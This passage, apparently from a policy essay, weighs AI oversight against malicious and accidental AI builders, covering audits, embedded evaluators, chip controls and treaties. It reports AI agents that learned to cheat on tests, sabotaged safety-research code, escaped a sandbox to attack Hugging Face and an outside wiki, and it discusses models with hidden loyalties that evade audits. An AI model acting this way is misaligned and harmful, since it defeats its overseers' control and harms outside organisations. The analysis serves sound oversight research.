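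All these researchers chose harmful training examples on purpose, which a well-meaning company would not do. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) studied a case closer to an accident. They used programming tasks from Anthropic's real training and a model that had information about how to cheat on them. After learning to cheat, the model also began to misbehave in other ways. When the researchers asked it to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the work 12 per cent of the time.

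OpenAI found a similar starting point when it investigated the Hugging Face attack. Its training had sometimes rewarded models for cheating or for probing systems they were not supposed to touch, and both behaviours became more common in training runs that led to the main model. This doesn't establish that emergent misalignment caused the attack. The agents were trying to pass a test, and OpenAI saw little evidence that they tried to deceive human reviewers, as opposed to automated graders. But OpenAI had unknowingly rewarded behaviour it didn't want, and that didn't require a malicious employee.

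### Is a deliberate builder worse?

Pistono and Yampolskiy could accept much of this. They include missing oversight among the risky practices likely to produce a malevolent AI even when the designers are ill-informed "but not purposefully malevolent". Their paper is known for discussing malicious builders, but it also recommends oversight as a protection against honest mistakes.

Proponents of the argument would reply that a malicious builder can make the harm more severe. Yampolskiy argued in his taxonomy that a deliberate builder can combine every accidental failure with intent. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were looking for test answers. Someone could give equally capable agents a much worse goal, and OpenAI expects attackers to use groups of agents in this way soon.

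A deliberate builder will also resist correction. OpenAI stopped the test soon after the alert of 19 July and had shut the main model down completely by 25 July. A builder who wanted the attack to succeed would have ignored the alert or used it to learn what to hide. Accidents at a cooperative company tend to end once people understand them, but the people running a malicious project may fight attempts to stop it even after it is discovered.

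This reply is strong, but it assumes the malicious builder is unusually competent. Intent adds to the danger only as far as the builder can control the result, and malicious builders have accidents too. If emergent misalignment carries over to their projects, a model trained for one harmful purpose may start behaving badly in other contexts, which could alert testers and make the system less useful to its maker.

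The relative risk of accidental and deliberate harm depends on how often each occurs as well as how severe it is. If accidents are 100 times as common as deliberate cases, the average deliberate case has to do 100 times as much damage to matter equally. A gap that large is plausible, since the accidents so far have led to some stolen data and a lot of lost staff time, while the deliberate case might be a coup. But accidents may not stay this mild as models improve.

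Counting known cases doesn't settle whether a harmful AI needs a malicious builder. Apart from small episodes such as the altered instructions at xAI, the known failures inside frontier developers were accidents. But OpenAI and Anthropic chose to publish their failures, which a malicious builder would not do, so deliberate cases may be missing from the count.

### Would outside oversight have helped?

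Both OpenAI and Anthropic had safety staff, monitoring tools and written procedures, and their agents still broke into other organisations. This is strong evidence against relying on internal oversight alone. If a company can overlook hundreds of agents that nobody was hiding, it could also overlook a project that an executive was hiding.

In November 2026, Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be safely released. The article, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), drew on more than two dozen sources, which is a lot for a news story but can't show how widespread the view is. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. The attack on Hugging Face supports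 this, since a model that OpenAI never meant to release carried out most of the attack.

Outside oversight might not have prevented the incidents. A review before release would not have covered that model, and reporting rules might have been too slow. If OpenAI had been obliged to report what it found on 5 July, California's usual 15-day deadline would have expired on 20 July, a week after the attack ended. New York's 72-hour deadline would have expired on 8 July, three days before the agents broke into Hugging Face, but a regulator would have had to read the report, understand it and order a pause in those three days.

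Outsiders also make mistakes. Irregular, an independent company with expertise in these tests, didn't know that its test environment was connected to the internet. AISI had an incident of its own. A regulator with 36 staff would probably not have spotted a faulty setting in one of many thousands of test runs.

An outside rule could have helped most between 5 and 7 July. OpenAI knew by 5 July that its agents had taken control of an internal service, and it restarted its cyber tests two days later. If the law had required an independent reviewer to confirm that the sandbox was secure before testing resumed, the reviewer might have asked why the agents were communicating. Such a rule would do much less against a malicious builder, who would not report the first breach.

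Even the outside review that followed had limits that a regulator need not accept. METR and Redwood Research, which took no payment from OpenAI, agreed to review only the agents' behaviour. Greenblatt notes that this scope left out whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked and how well the company had investigated the incident. The AI Office can demand answers on both, unless the research exemption prevents it.

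## Could oversight itself raise the risk?

The case for oversight assumes that it hinders malicious builders more than it helps them. There are six objections to this assumption. The people who raise them mostly have ordinary companies in mind, so the implications for malicious builders have to be inferred.

### Hiding or moving abroad

A developer who finds the rules too strict can move to a country with weaker ones, or stay and work in secret. Either way, regulators can no longer monitor work they could have monitored under milder rules.

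American politicians and investors usually make this argument about China. House Speaker Mike Johnson rejected a moratorium on AI development because "we will lose our edge to China", according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Benzinga's *David Sacks Calls AI Regulation a 'Trojan Horse'* (2026) reports a warning from the investor Chamath Palihapitiya that excessive restrictions could drive capital out of the United States. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser who now co-chairs the president's science and technology council, thinks a federal AI agency would make models wait for approval while China adopted no such constraints (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*; the DMV is the American office that licenses drivers).

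Evidence from other industries is mixed. Economists have studied "pollution havens", countries that attract dirty industries with lax environmental rules, for decades. They have generally found that strict rules push some production abroad, but less than the industries warn, partly because many of the dirtiest plants are hard to move. Shipping is a more worrying precedent, because shipowners can often escape strict rules by registering a vessel in another country without relocating their business.

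A developer training frontier models can't quickly move its data centres abroad, because a new one needs land, chips and an enormous power supply. But it might rent existing computing power in another country and run the training from home. Once the model is finished, anyone who has it can copy it to another country. Someone who only adapts a released model needs so little hardware that they have little reason to move. Strict rules in one country would therefore probably constrain large developers for at least a few years but have little effect on small groups.

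Governments may also gain less from lax rules than the objection assumes. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that accidents mainly harm the country that allows them. They point out that nuclear power, unlike nuclear weapons, did not lead to an arms race. Their argument is less convincing for AI agents that can reach foreign systems, as OpenAI's agents did when they took over a German wiki. Narayanan and Kapoor also exclude cyberattacks on other countries from this argument, though a malicious builder might want to carry out such attacks.

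Kahn replies that China already has stricter laws than the United States on data labelling and on identifying AI-generated content. Those laws have little to do with dangerous capabilities. His better example is that the United States won the Cold War while strictly regulating nuclear material. Even Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic and a leading advocate of regulation, rejects a general pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first" (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). But according to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he thinks the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. The two sides disagree mostly about how much delay is acceptable.

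Secrecy at home may be a bigger problem than flight abroad. Malicious builders would hide under any rules, but strict rules could persuade honest developers to hide too, and secrecy would no longer be a useful warning sign. Suppose a country has 100 AI projects, two of them malicious. If only three honest projects stay off the official register, two of the five unregistered projects are malicious, and investigators can look at all five. If burdensome rules keep 38 honest projects off it, only two of the 40 unregistered projects are malicious. This is a good reason to make registration quick and cheap, but not to abandon the register.

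### Rules that only large companies can afford

Regulatory capture happens when a company or industry bends regulation to serve its own interests. Sacks has accused Anthropic of this since at least October 2025, when he said it was running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). In November 2026, he made the same charge against Amodei's plan for frontier AI legislation, which includes mandatory risk assessments and outside testing. Sacks objected that these are fixed costs, which big companies can absorb but the makers of many small custom models can't (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*).

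A fixed compliance cost takes a larger share of a small company's revenue than of a large one's. A cost of $20 million a year, for example, would be 0.03 per cent of Anthropic's revenue, which was running at $65 billion a year in August, according to Kahn. For a start-up with revenue of $50 million, it would be 40 per cent. If such costs drove smaller companies out, fewer independent developers would be left to notice a malicious project at one of the remaining companies, or to examine its models for secret loyalties.

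Some supporters of regulation also distrust Amodei's role. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that a commercial race makes serious harm more likely, but asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. He notes that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow down and is preparing to sell shares to the public.

Amodei replies that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. According to Kahn, many of the rules it has supported exempt companies below a certain revenue or training budget, or apply only to the most advanced models. Kahn adds that safety rules don't have to destroy competition. He points out that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety laws, but admits that large chains probably find it easier to comply.

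Sacks has come close to accepting this reply. In October 2026, he wrote that some ideas in a draft bill, which he said Anthropic had written, "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies". He objected to the bill's threshold, which covers models whose training takes more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

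He has a point about fixed thresholds. If computing gets 30 per cent cheaper every year, a training run that costs $50 million today will cost about $8 million in five years, and a rule meant for the largest companies will also cover start-ups. Legislators could avoid this by requiring regular updates to the threshold.

However, a threshold high enough to exempt every start-up might also exempt a small malicious builder. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models, especially those that people can download and customise. Legislators could exempt small companies from expensive duties, such as outside audits, but still require cheap ones, such as registration and incident reporting, from any developer whose models could be dangerous.

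Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks prefers product liability to an approval system. Relying on liability would spare start-ups the cost of seeking permission. Amodei wants regulation as well as liability, which is clearly better against malicious builders because the threat of a lawsuit would hardly deter them.

### A single point to seize

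In the same dispute, Sacks wrote that Amodei thinks frontier AI is too powerful to distribute, whereas Sacks and his allies think it is "too powerful to centralize". Centralization is a harder problem for oversight than compliance costs are. An agency that can license, inspect and shut down AI projects has a kind of power over AI that no company has. A malicious leader who gained control of the agency could use all of that power to close down rivals and protect their own project.

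The US government already has some power of this kind. Kahn reports that the Trump administration temporarily restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model in June 2026. In a later Knight First Amendment Institute essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan call the government's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk a worrying example of state control. Neither case is evidence of malice, but a malicious government could use the same powers.

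Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups warns about an extreme form of centralisation, in which a country merges all its frontier AI development into one project. Nobody outside would know enough about secret loyalties to check the project's models. The project's own audits would be unreliable too, because the AI systems doing them might be disloyal. No competitors would push the project to share its best capabilities, and no independent developer could build a system to monitor its models. The government and armed forces would also depend on one supplier, so a single hidden loyalty could affect all their AI systems.

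Centralisation also has advantages. Davidson and his co-authors acknowledge that it could end the race between companies, pay for more safety work and make models harder to steal. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* concludes that centralising is probably bad on balance because it would concentrate power, but stresses that this conclusion is very uncertain. Even *AI centralization and the One Ring*, a deliberately one-sided essay against a single project, concedes that decentralised development may make it harder to maintain high safety standards.

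Davidson and his co-authors nevertheless want governments to increase their oversight of frontier developers. This is consistent, because a single project leaves fewer people who can stop a plot, and the oversight they propose would add more. They want technical experts in the executive and the legislature, and they want developers to share information with independent auditors and with legislators from all major parties. They admit that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards on the way to seizing power. But the head of a company can't abolish government oversight alone, the way they could abolish an internal rule.

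Dividing oversight among several bodies helps only if they are independent of one another. If a plot has to control three independent bodies, and has a 10 per cent chance of controlling each, its chance of controlling all three is 1 in 1,000. If the same president appoints the heads of all three, the chance could be close to 10 per cent. For any centralised project, Forethought recommends oversight by legislative committees and courts, and ideally by allied countries. The same arrangement seems wise for a licensing agency.

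### Protecting the model or the target

Narayanan and Kapoor think much of the debate about keeping powerful AI from bad actors is misdirected. They use "nonproliferation" for policies that limit who can obtain powerful AI, such as export controls on chips, licences to build or distribute models, and bans on open-weight models. They prefer "resilience", their term for preparing society to limit harm and recover from it, whoever causes it.

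| Threat | Protection at the model | Protection at the point of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent emails | Train models to refuse to write them | Filter emails, secure browsers and train staff |
| Cyberattacks | Restrict access to capable models | Use AI to find and repair weaknesses first, and pay people who report them |
| Biological attacks | Remove dangerous knowledge from models | Screen orders for synthetic DNA, and control materials and equipment |

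They argue that nonproliferation is unenforceable because the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread and training keeps getting cheaper. Malicious people "can simply ignore licensing requirements". Monitoring data centres also becomes less practical as training requires less computing power. In the later essay, they contrast this with nuclear weapons, which require enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck that is hard to avoid. Even with that bottleneck, nuclear nonproliferation has taken decades of diplomacy, inspections and sometimes military confrontation.

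Protections inside a model also lack context. A model that writes a persuasive email can't distinguish a user who is selling shoes from one who is trying to steal a password. An email filter or a bank may have more information.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nonproliferation can increase the danger. With only a few permitted models, one flaw could affect thousands of products, much as computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Fewer researchers would have the access they need for safety work. Defenders would also lose tools they need, while determined attackers trained their own.

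The journalist Derek Thompson accepts Kapoor and Narayanan's view that AI will change the labour market slowly, but not their view of its dangers. By their account, he argues that AI differs from earlier technologies because it can develop dangerous abilities that even its developers don't foresee. He thinks this justifies extraordinary government action, including bans on selling products that are too dangerous. The blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, also finds their economic forecast fairly plausible but rejects the idea that AI is an ordinary technology.

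Kapoor and Narayanan answer Thompson with examples of past overreach. The US government once restricted exports of encryption software and criminally investigated a programmer who had released such software. Officials and courts later rolled back the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking. Kapoor and Narayanan also warn that a government serious about nonproliferation would have to keep adding restrictions, because open-weight models are only months behind the frontier.

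They concede more than the title of their first essay suggests. They expect a rough transition in which schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk, and they say restricting access might help in the short run. They also admit the US federal government is bad at the patient, coordinated work that resilience requires. Thompson's side could fairly reply that defences that are never built would protect people no better than licensing rules that nobody follows.

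Restricting attackers' access to a new capability for a few months can greatly reduce the risk of disaster if defenders use the time. Suppose the capability gives attackers a 2 per cent chance each month of causing a disaster, until defenders finish repairs that take nine months. If everyone gets the capability at once, the chance of a disaster is about 17 per cent. If defenders get it six months early, attackers have only three months and the chance falls to about 6 per cent. But if nobody starts the repairs, the restriction only postpones the danger. Nonproliferation and resilience therefore work best together.

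Resilience is weakest against a malicious builder inside a frontier company. Narayanan and Kapoor expect defenders to do well because defenders usually have tools as good as the attackers', and often have better access to the systems they protect. But a chief executive with exclusive use of the best model would have better tools than the defenders. If the model had a secret loyalty and defenders relied on it to protect their networks, their defence would be compromised. Only people who could examine the model and its development would have a good chance of discovering the loyalty.

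Narayanan and Kapoor support that kind of scrutiny, including transparency requirements for developers of high-stakes systems, mandatory incident reporting, whistleblower protections, and legal protection for outside researchers. They also suggest having several regulators instead of one. They object to gatekeeping, but most of the oversight that could expose a malicious insider doesn't require it.

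### Audits that reassure too easily

An audit can also make people less safe if they trust it too much. Suppose an army's own tests would catch 40 per cent of models with a hidden loyalty. A new law then requires an outside audit that catches 20 per cent, and the army stops its own tests because the models are now certified. The chance of catching a disloyal model falls from 40 to 20 per cent. If the army had kept testing and the two checks were independent, the chance would have risen to 52 per cent.

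Oversight has given false assurance in other industries. Volkswagen's cars had official certificates while they broke the emission limits, and auditors in Gujarat reported that most of the dirty factories were clean. According to Quartz, Amodei has warned that sloppy overreach in AI regulation invites "safety theater", a term that usually means precautions that look impressive but protect nobody. A malicious executive might welcome a shallow audit, because passing it would make later accusations sound less credible.

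The obvious remedy is deeper audits. Forethought wants auditors to examine a model's parameters and training data, and ideally the code that trained it, the history of changes to that code and other records. Adding a secret loyalty may require unusual techniques, which are much easier to spot in these records than in a model's answers. Auditors should also publish which kinds of deception their tests could have caught, since customers might then keep testing for the rest. A shallow audit may still catch careless developers, but nobody should treat it as evidence that a model has no hidden purpose.

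### When sanctions hit the wrong developers

Oversight could also help malicious builders by holding back honest developers who would have built useful things, including defences. Researchers have used evolutionary game theory, in which players tend to copy whoever is doing well, to study when sanctions hold back honest developers. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts, Santos and Pereira, 2021) presents the main model.

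Two teams race to develop a powerful AI product. In each round, a team can follow safety precautions, which cost money, or skip them and move *s* times as fast. The first to finish wins a large prize, and teams that finish together share it. A team that skips precautions has a probability *p* of suffering a disaster and losing everything it has won.

When the prize is much larger than the other payoffs, the results depend on only *s* and *p*. If both teams skip precautions, they win prizes *s* times as fast but keep them with probability 1 − *p*. Skipping is better for the two teams together if *s*(1 − *p*) is greater than 1, which means that *p* is below 1 − 1/*s*. But a fast team that faces a careful one takes the whole prize, so carelessness spreads until *p* reaches 1 − 1/(3*s*). With *s* = 1.5, this gives three zones:

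| Risk of disaster for a careless team | What teams end up doing | What is best for the teams together |
|---|---|---|
| Below 33 per cent | Skip precautions | Skip precautions |
| 33 to 78 per cent | Skip precautions | Take precautions |
| Above 78 per cent | Take precautions | Take precautions |

Only the middle zone needs regulation. At a risk of 50 per cent, for example, two careful teams can each expect 0.5 of a prize in the time a race normally takes, while two careless teams can each expect only 0.375. But a careless team with a careful rival can expect 0.75, so both teams are tempted to be careless.

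Han and colleagues modelled a sanction as a loss of speed. Punishing every team that skips precautions reduces unsafe development in the middle zone, but it can also suppress risk-taking in the low-risk zone, where speed benefits the teams, especially when punishment is easy to impose and slows the punished team a lot. A regulator could avoid this problem by punishing only in the middle zone, but it would have to know the risk in advance, which is difficult with a new technology.

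The paper's solution is to let teams promise to be safe before the race, and to punish only those that break their promise. In the model, this reduces unsafe development in the middle zone more than punishment alone does, without suppressing useful work in the low-risk zone.

The model's promises work because somebody punishes the teams that break them. Companies also chose to sign the White House Accord, but it is only "morally binding".

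The low-risk zone also looks larger than it should, because a disaster in the model harms only the team responsible. If it also caused outsiders losses equal to the value of the prize, skipping precautions would be worthwhile only below a risk of about 17 per cent. If those losses were nine times the prize, the limit would be about 3 per cent. The warning about over-regulation is therefore reasonable for ordinary products but much weaker for AI that could harm millions of people.

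In *Trust or Check?* (2026), a related model of users and developers, stronger punishment makes safe development more attractive in the long run, and weak enforcement lets unsafe development persist or even dominate. Higher penalties did not reduce violations in the inspection game because inspectors there relax when developers behave better, whereas the regulators in *Trust or Check?* don't adapt at all. An agency whose budget shrinks after a few years without incidents would be closer to the inspection game.

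An experiment with people by Fernández Domingos and Han also gives reason for caution about the thresholds. As in the model, unsafe development was 1.5 times as fast as safe development. By the model's thresholds, carelessness should therefore have been common at a maximum risk of 60 per cent and rare at 90 per cent, but they found no significant difference between the two.

The players in these models skip tests to finish sooner, but none is malicious, and a disaster is a loss to them, as it is in the race model by Armstrong and colleagues. A malicious builder could make a promise it doesn't intend to keep, or escape sanctions by refusing to promise. The models are useful for estimating how much oversight burdens honest developers, but not for working out how a regulator could stop a malicious one.

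### Objections to oversight or to its design?

Any oversight that hinders malicious builders also gives them a reason to move elsewhere or work in secret. Good design can reduce this effect but not remove it. The point that malicious people ignore licences also applies widely, but it limits what oversight can achieve without raising the risk, since a cult that ignores a licence is no more dangerous than before.

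The other objections are to particular designs of oversight: high fixed costs for small companies, one agency or project with all the power, bans that keep good tools from defenders, shallow audits, and blanket sanctions on low-risk work. A legislature can avoid each of these problems, though the remedies sometimes conflict. For example, deeper audits cost more, which favours large companies, and giving more overseers access to a model gives thieves more people to target.

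The earlier example of 20 groups shows roughly how badly oversight would have to backfire to raise the total risk. Without oversight, half of the attempts to build a malevolent AI succeeded, and the chance of at least one success was 9.5 per cent. With 15 groups under oversight, and half of their would-be builders moving out of reach, that chance fell to 6.8 per cent. To bring it back to 9.5 per cent, oversight would also have to raise the success rate of the attempts it fails to stop from 50 to about 71 per cent. A ban that kept the best models from the people who defend hospitals and power grids might conceivably do that, but it is hard to see how a register, an incident report or a protected whistleblower could.

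## Which safeguards are proposed, and would they stop a deliberate builder?

A safeguard can be well worth having and still do nothing about somebody who means harm. Four kinds of malicious builder make a fair test:

- **A chief executive** of a frontier developer, who can give staff orders and dismiss them
- **A single insider**, such as an engineer who works on a model but has no power over colleagues
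- **A small outside group**, such as a cult or a gang, that adapts a model somebody else has released
- **A state** that runs its own frontier project or has taken one over

### Permission to train or release a model

The oversight board that Yampolskiy proposed in 2013 would have reviewed research before it began. The closest equivalent now under discussion is a government power to block dangerous models, part of the legislative plan Amodei published in November 2026. Under the plan, as quoted in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), companies would have to assess the risks each time they started to train a frontier model or to use one internally. Government agencies, or outside organisations that they license, would also test the models. The government could block the training, internal use or release of any model that posed an unacceptable risk to the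 public.

This plan covers internal models, which Senator Warner's bill does not. It would also have models tested by people who don't work for the chief executive. Lifland, who writes for the AI Futures Project, an AI forecasting group, thinks disputes over individual decisions are unavoidable because the science of risk assessment is still poor. He would still rather have the government make these decisions than the companies.

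Whether a law would stop a deliberate builder depends heavily on how dangerous a model has to be before the government can act. Under an earlier draft bill from Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. A model secretly loyal to a chief executive might not meet these conditions, because it would stay under its developer's control and might do no harm for years.

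Amodei's November wording is broader, so it is more useful against a malicious executive but also easier for a malicious government to abuse. He wants a well-defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary decisions. Stan reported that the September Senate draft would let a company challenge a decision in federal court.

A power to block would do little about a single insider, since the agency would see only the work that the company knows about. A small group would never apply for permission, although blocking an open-weight release would keep the group from getting that model. A state building a malicious AI could give itself permission. Congress has passed none of these proposals. AI legislation had largely stalled by 30 November, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026), though that could change when Democrats take control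 of both chambers in January.

### A waiting period between generations

Amodei also proposes a delay between finishing a significantly more capable model and using it to improve future models. The delay would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and an agency could lengthen it. He wants to prevent AI models from building their own successors without any human involvement or understanding.

Anthropic has started on a smaller scale. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company will try a 14-day wait. It has also delayed its next model's pretraining, the first main stage of training, by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the model's parameters and improve its alignment.

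Lifland and his colleagues have estimated how much these measures would delay AI development. A wait of 60 to 90 days, applied to every improvement from January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. If Anthropic's 14-day wait stayed in force throughout this period, it would delay the first milestone by about two weeks and the second by about four. The six-week delay to pretraining would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime. These figures are medians from very wide ranges.

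The wait could also help against a malicious chief executive by giving inspectors time to examine each generation of models before it could influence the next. In the coup scenario, each generation passes its secret loyalty to its successor. Over five generations, a wait of 60 to 90 days for each generation would give inspectors 300 to 450 days in total, while Anthropic's version would give them 70.

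The time is useful only if somebody inspects the models and can check that the company isn't already using them. The rule also applies only to models with much greater capabilities, so it could miss a loyalty, which doesn't have to make a model more capable.

### Auditors and embedded evaluators

Tests that examine only a model's answers can miss a hidden loyalty. In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) consider such tests inadequate for national security. Auditors who can examine a model's parameters often find things that these tests miss, but a thorough search of a frontier model takes a great deal of computing power.

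For companies that refuse to give outsiders full access, Forethought suggests a compromise in which an internal team audits with more access and external auditors with less. That might catch a single insider, but a malicious chief executive would control the internal team. Forethought also wants more research on detecting secret loyalties that builds on a 2025 study by Marks and colleagues of how to audit language models for hidden objectives.

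Auditors can also arrive too late. Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, which happened much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it is preparing to do embedded evaluation. But the argument seems right, since OpenAI never planned to release the model that did most of the damage.

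Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a company with roughly the access of an employee. They can watch a model take shape in training, follow the decisions about it and talk to staff, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Amodei wants the law to require them at every frontier company. Two companies have started voluntarily:

- Anthropic began giving METR employee-like access in October 2026, and METR will publish its risk assessments, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees are involved, and Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).
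- OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but says the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised.

There is some evidence that this kind of access helps outsiders find problems a company has missed. Earlier in 2026, David Rein, a METR employee, spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. He found several new vulnerabilities, Charnock and colleagues report. British and American government testers with access to unreleased safeguards at Anthropic and OpenAI had also found weaknesses, and the companies used those findings to strengthen the safeguards. These results are weaker evidence that access would expose secret loyalties, because a tester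 can demonstrate a security flaw by exploiting it but has no equally direct way to demonstrate a hidden purpose.

The evaluators' independence is uncertain too. Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them. Anthropic and the consulting company Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of evaluation over five years. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses and governments use AI, so it may not want to antagonize a leading supplier. Anthropic's draft bill would let companies pay their evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. The experiment in Gujarat suggests that this condition is too weak, since auditors there had reason to please the plants that chose them.

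Embedded evaluators would be among the best checks on a single insider, because the insider can't control what the evaluators examine. They could also expose a chief executive's project for as long as they kept their access. They would have no access to a small outside group, and a state would choose its own evaluators.

### Chips and data centres

Governments that monitor chips and data centres can learn how much computing power a project has and where it is, but not what the project is for. They can, however, stop a builder from getting more computing power. The United States already restricts exports of advanced chips. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei supports three further bills (MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security) as part of his answer to the worry that China would overtake a more cautious United States.

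Chip controls can slow a foreign state that relies on imported chips. They don't restrain the government that enforces them, or a chief executive whose company already has the chips. A small group that adapts a released model needs too few chips for anyone to notice.

The AI Futures Project would go further and limit the computing power that companies spend on AI research. Lifland thinks this is more promising than blocking models at certain levels of capability. To enforce the limit, an inspector would have to know both how many chips a company had and what it was using them for. Records of that use could also expose a large training run that a chief executive had kept from the board.

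### Protection for whistleblowers

Employees can notice things that no inspector would think to ask about, but they need someone with the power to act on their reports. Forethought recommends giving whistleblowers secure reporting channels and protection from retaliation, as a backup in case other kinds of transparency fail. California's law provides some of this, but only for certain safety staff.

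Whistleblower protection helps most when a plot needs many people. If it raises each person's chance of exposing the plot from 5 to 20 per cent, the chance that a plot known to five people stays secret falls from 77 to 33 per cent. With only one accomplice, it falls from 95 to 80 per cent. As AI takes over the work of engineers, protecting the remaining staff will accomplish less.

Forethought therefore suggests that AI systems, too, should alert independent people when somebody asks for help with a coup. These alerts could replace some of the human witnesses. They would have to go to somebody outside the chief executive's control, and false alarms would have to be rare, or people would stop reading them.

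Whistleblower laws do little good in a state that punishes disclosure. The nearest substitute is refuge abroad, which defectors from Biopreparat found. In a small group of true believers, there may be no one who wants to report the group, though members do sometimes leave.

### A treaty with verification

No treaty limits the development of frontier AI. In September 2026, Amodei proposed that the United States seek coordination with China on AI safety while keeping its export controls. He has since praised the White House for steps towards an incident-reporting hotline with China. A hotline lets governments choose what to share, which makes it a much weaker safeguard than inspection.

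Lifland considers Amodei's plan too focused on one country. He thinks that making the risk very small would require slowing down for many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so the two countries would probably have to agree to it. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to gain time and show China that the United States is serious, then try very hard to negotiate.

A treaty is the only proposed safeguard aimed mainly at states. The Biological Weapons Convention shows how little a ban may achieve without inspectors. Inspectors for an AI treaty would need the right to visit data centres and learn what was running in them, and governments would resist this most for military systems. An agreement limiting the speed of AI development also wouldn't restrict its purpose, so a government could keep to the agreed pace and still build an AI loyal to one leader.

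Forethought mentions a different kind of agreement, modelled on the Quebec Agreement between the United States and Britain during the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme to build an atomic bomb. Governments could share authority over a joint AI project so that none of them controlled it alone. This might restrain a leader who came to power after the governments had signed, but a state that already planned to misuse AI would have no reason to invite partners.

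### Approvals, records and data checks

The remaining safeguards operate inside the developer. Banerjee and Aarne use the term "AI integrity" for keeping a system free of secret or unauthorised changes. They think foreign states are the most likely to attempt such changes, and that insiders and terrorist organisations are moderately likely to. They also think terrorists are less likely than states to succeed.

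They describe four defences: securing the computers and processes used for development, checking the training data, auditing the model, and monitoring or restricting it in use in case the other three fail. They judge that all four "remain significantly underdeveloped", the last most of all, and doubt that companies have enough commercial incentive to pay for the necessary research.

**Approval by several people.** Banerjee and Aarne want more than one person to authorise any change to training data and the deployment of any new model. Forethought wants several people to review all the code used in development, and different teams to control different stages. Suppose one employee in 200 would knowingly approve a malicious change. An insider who needs approval from two colleagues picked at random would have about a 1 in 40,000 chance of getting it. A chief executive with 1,000 employees could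 expect to find five willing ones and appoint two of them as approvers. To prevent this, somebody else would have to choose the approvers, or they would have to be chosen by lottery, as in Gujarat.

**Tamper-proof records.** A company can calculate a short code, called a digital fingerprint, from all of a model's parameters and store copies of the code in several safe places. If anyone later alters or replaces the model, the fingerprint no longer matches. This protects a finished model well, but it can't show that the model was sound when the company took the fingerprint.

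Checking a model during training is much harder, because its parameters change constantly and there is no fixed version to compare it with. Saving the model at every step would take enormous storage. Banerjee and Aarne hope for training runs that auditors can repeat exactly, but this needs more research. Permanent logs of who approved each change are easier to keep, and although they may not prevent a secret loyalty, they could help somebody trace it years later.

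**Training-data checks.** Developers can record where their data came from, filter out suspicious material and try to trace a model's behaviour to particular examples. Training sets are so large that even a very accurate filter lets some bad material through, and a stricter filter throws away more useful data. These checks could hinder an insider, or outsiders who try to corrupt public data, but a chief executive could order the team to make an exception.

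Banerjee and Aarne want the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, to write voluntary security standards at three levels:

| Level | The attackers it should withstand | Their resources |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Criminal groups, well-funded terrorists, disgruntled employees | About 10 experienced people and up to $1 million |
| 2 | Many foreign intelligence agencies | About 100 people for a year and up to $10 million |
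| 3 | The most capable states, on their highest-priority operations | 1,000 people for several years and close to $1 billion |

The highest level requires technology that doesn't exist yet. The scale doesn't apply to a chief executive, who can order staff to grant access and so needs no budget for breaking in.

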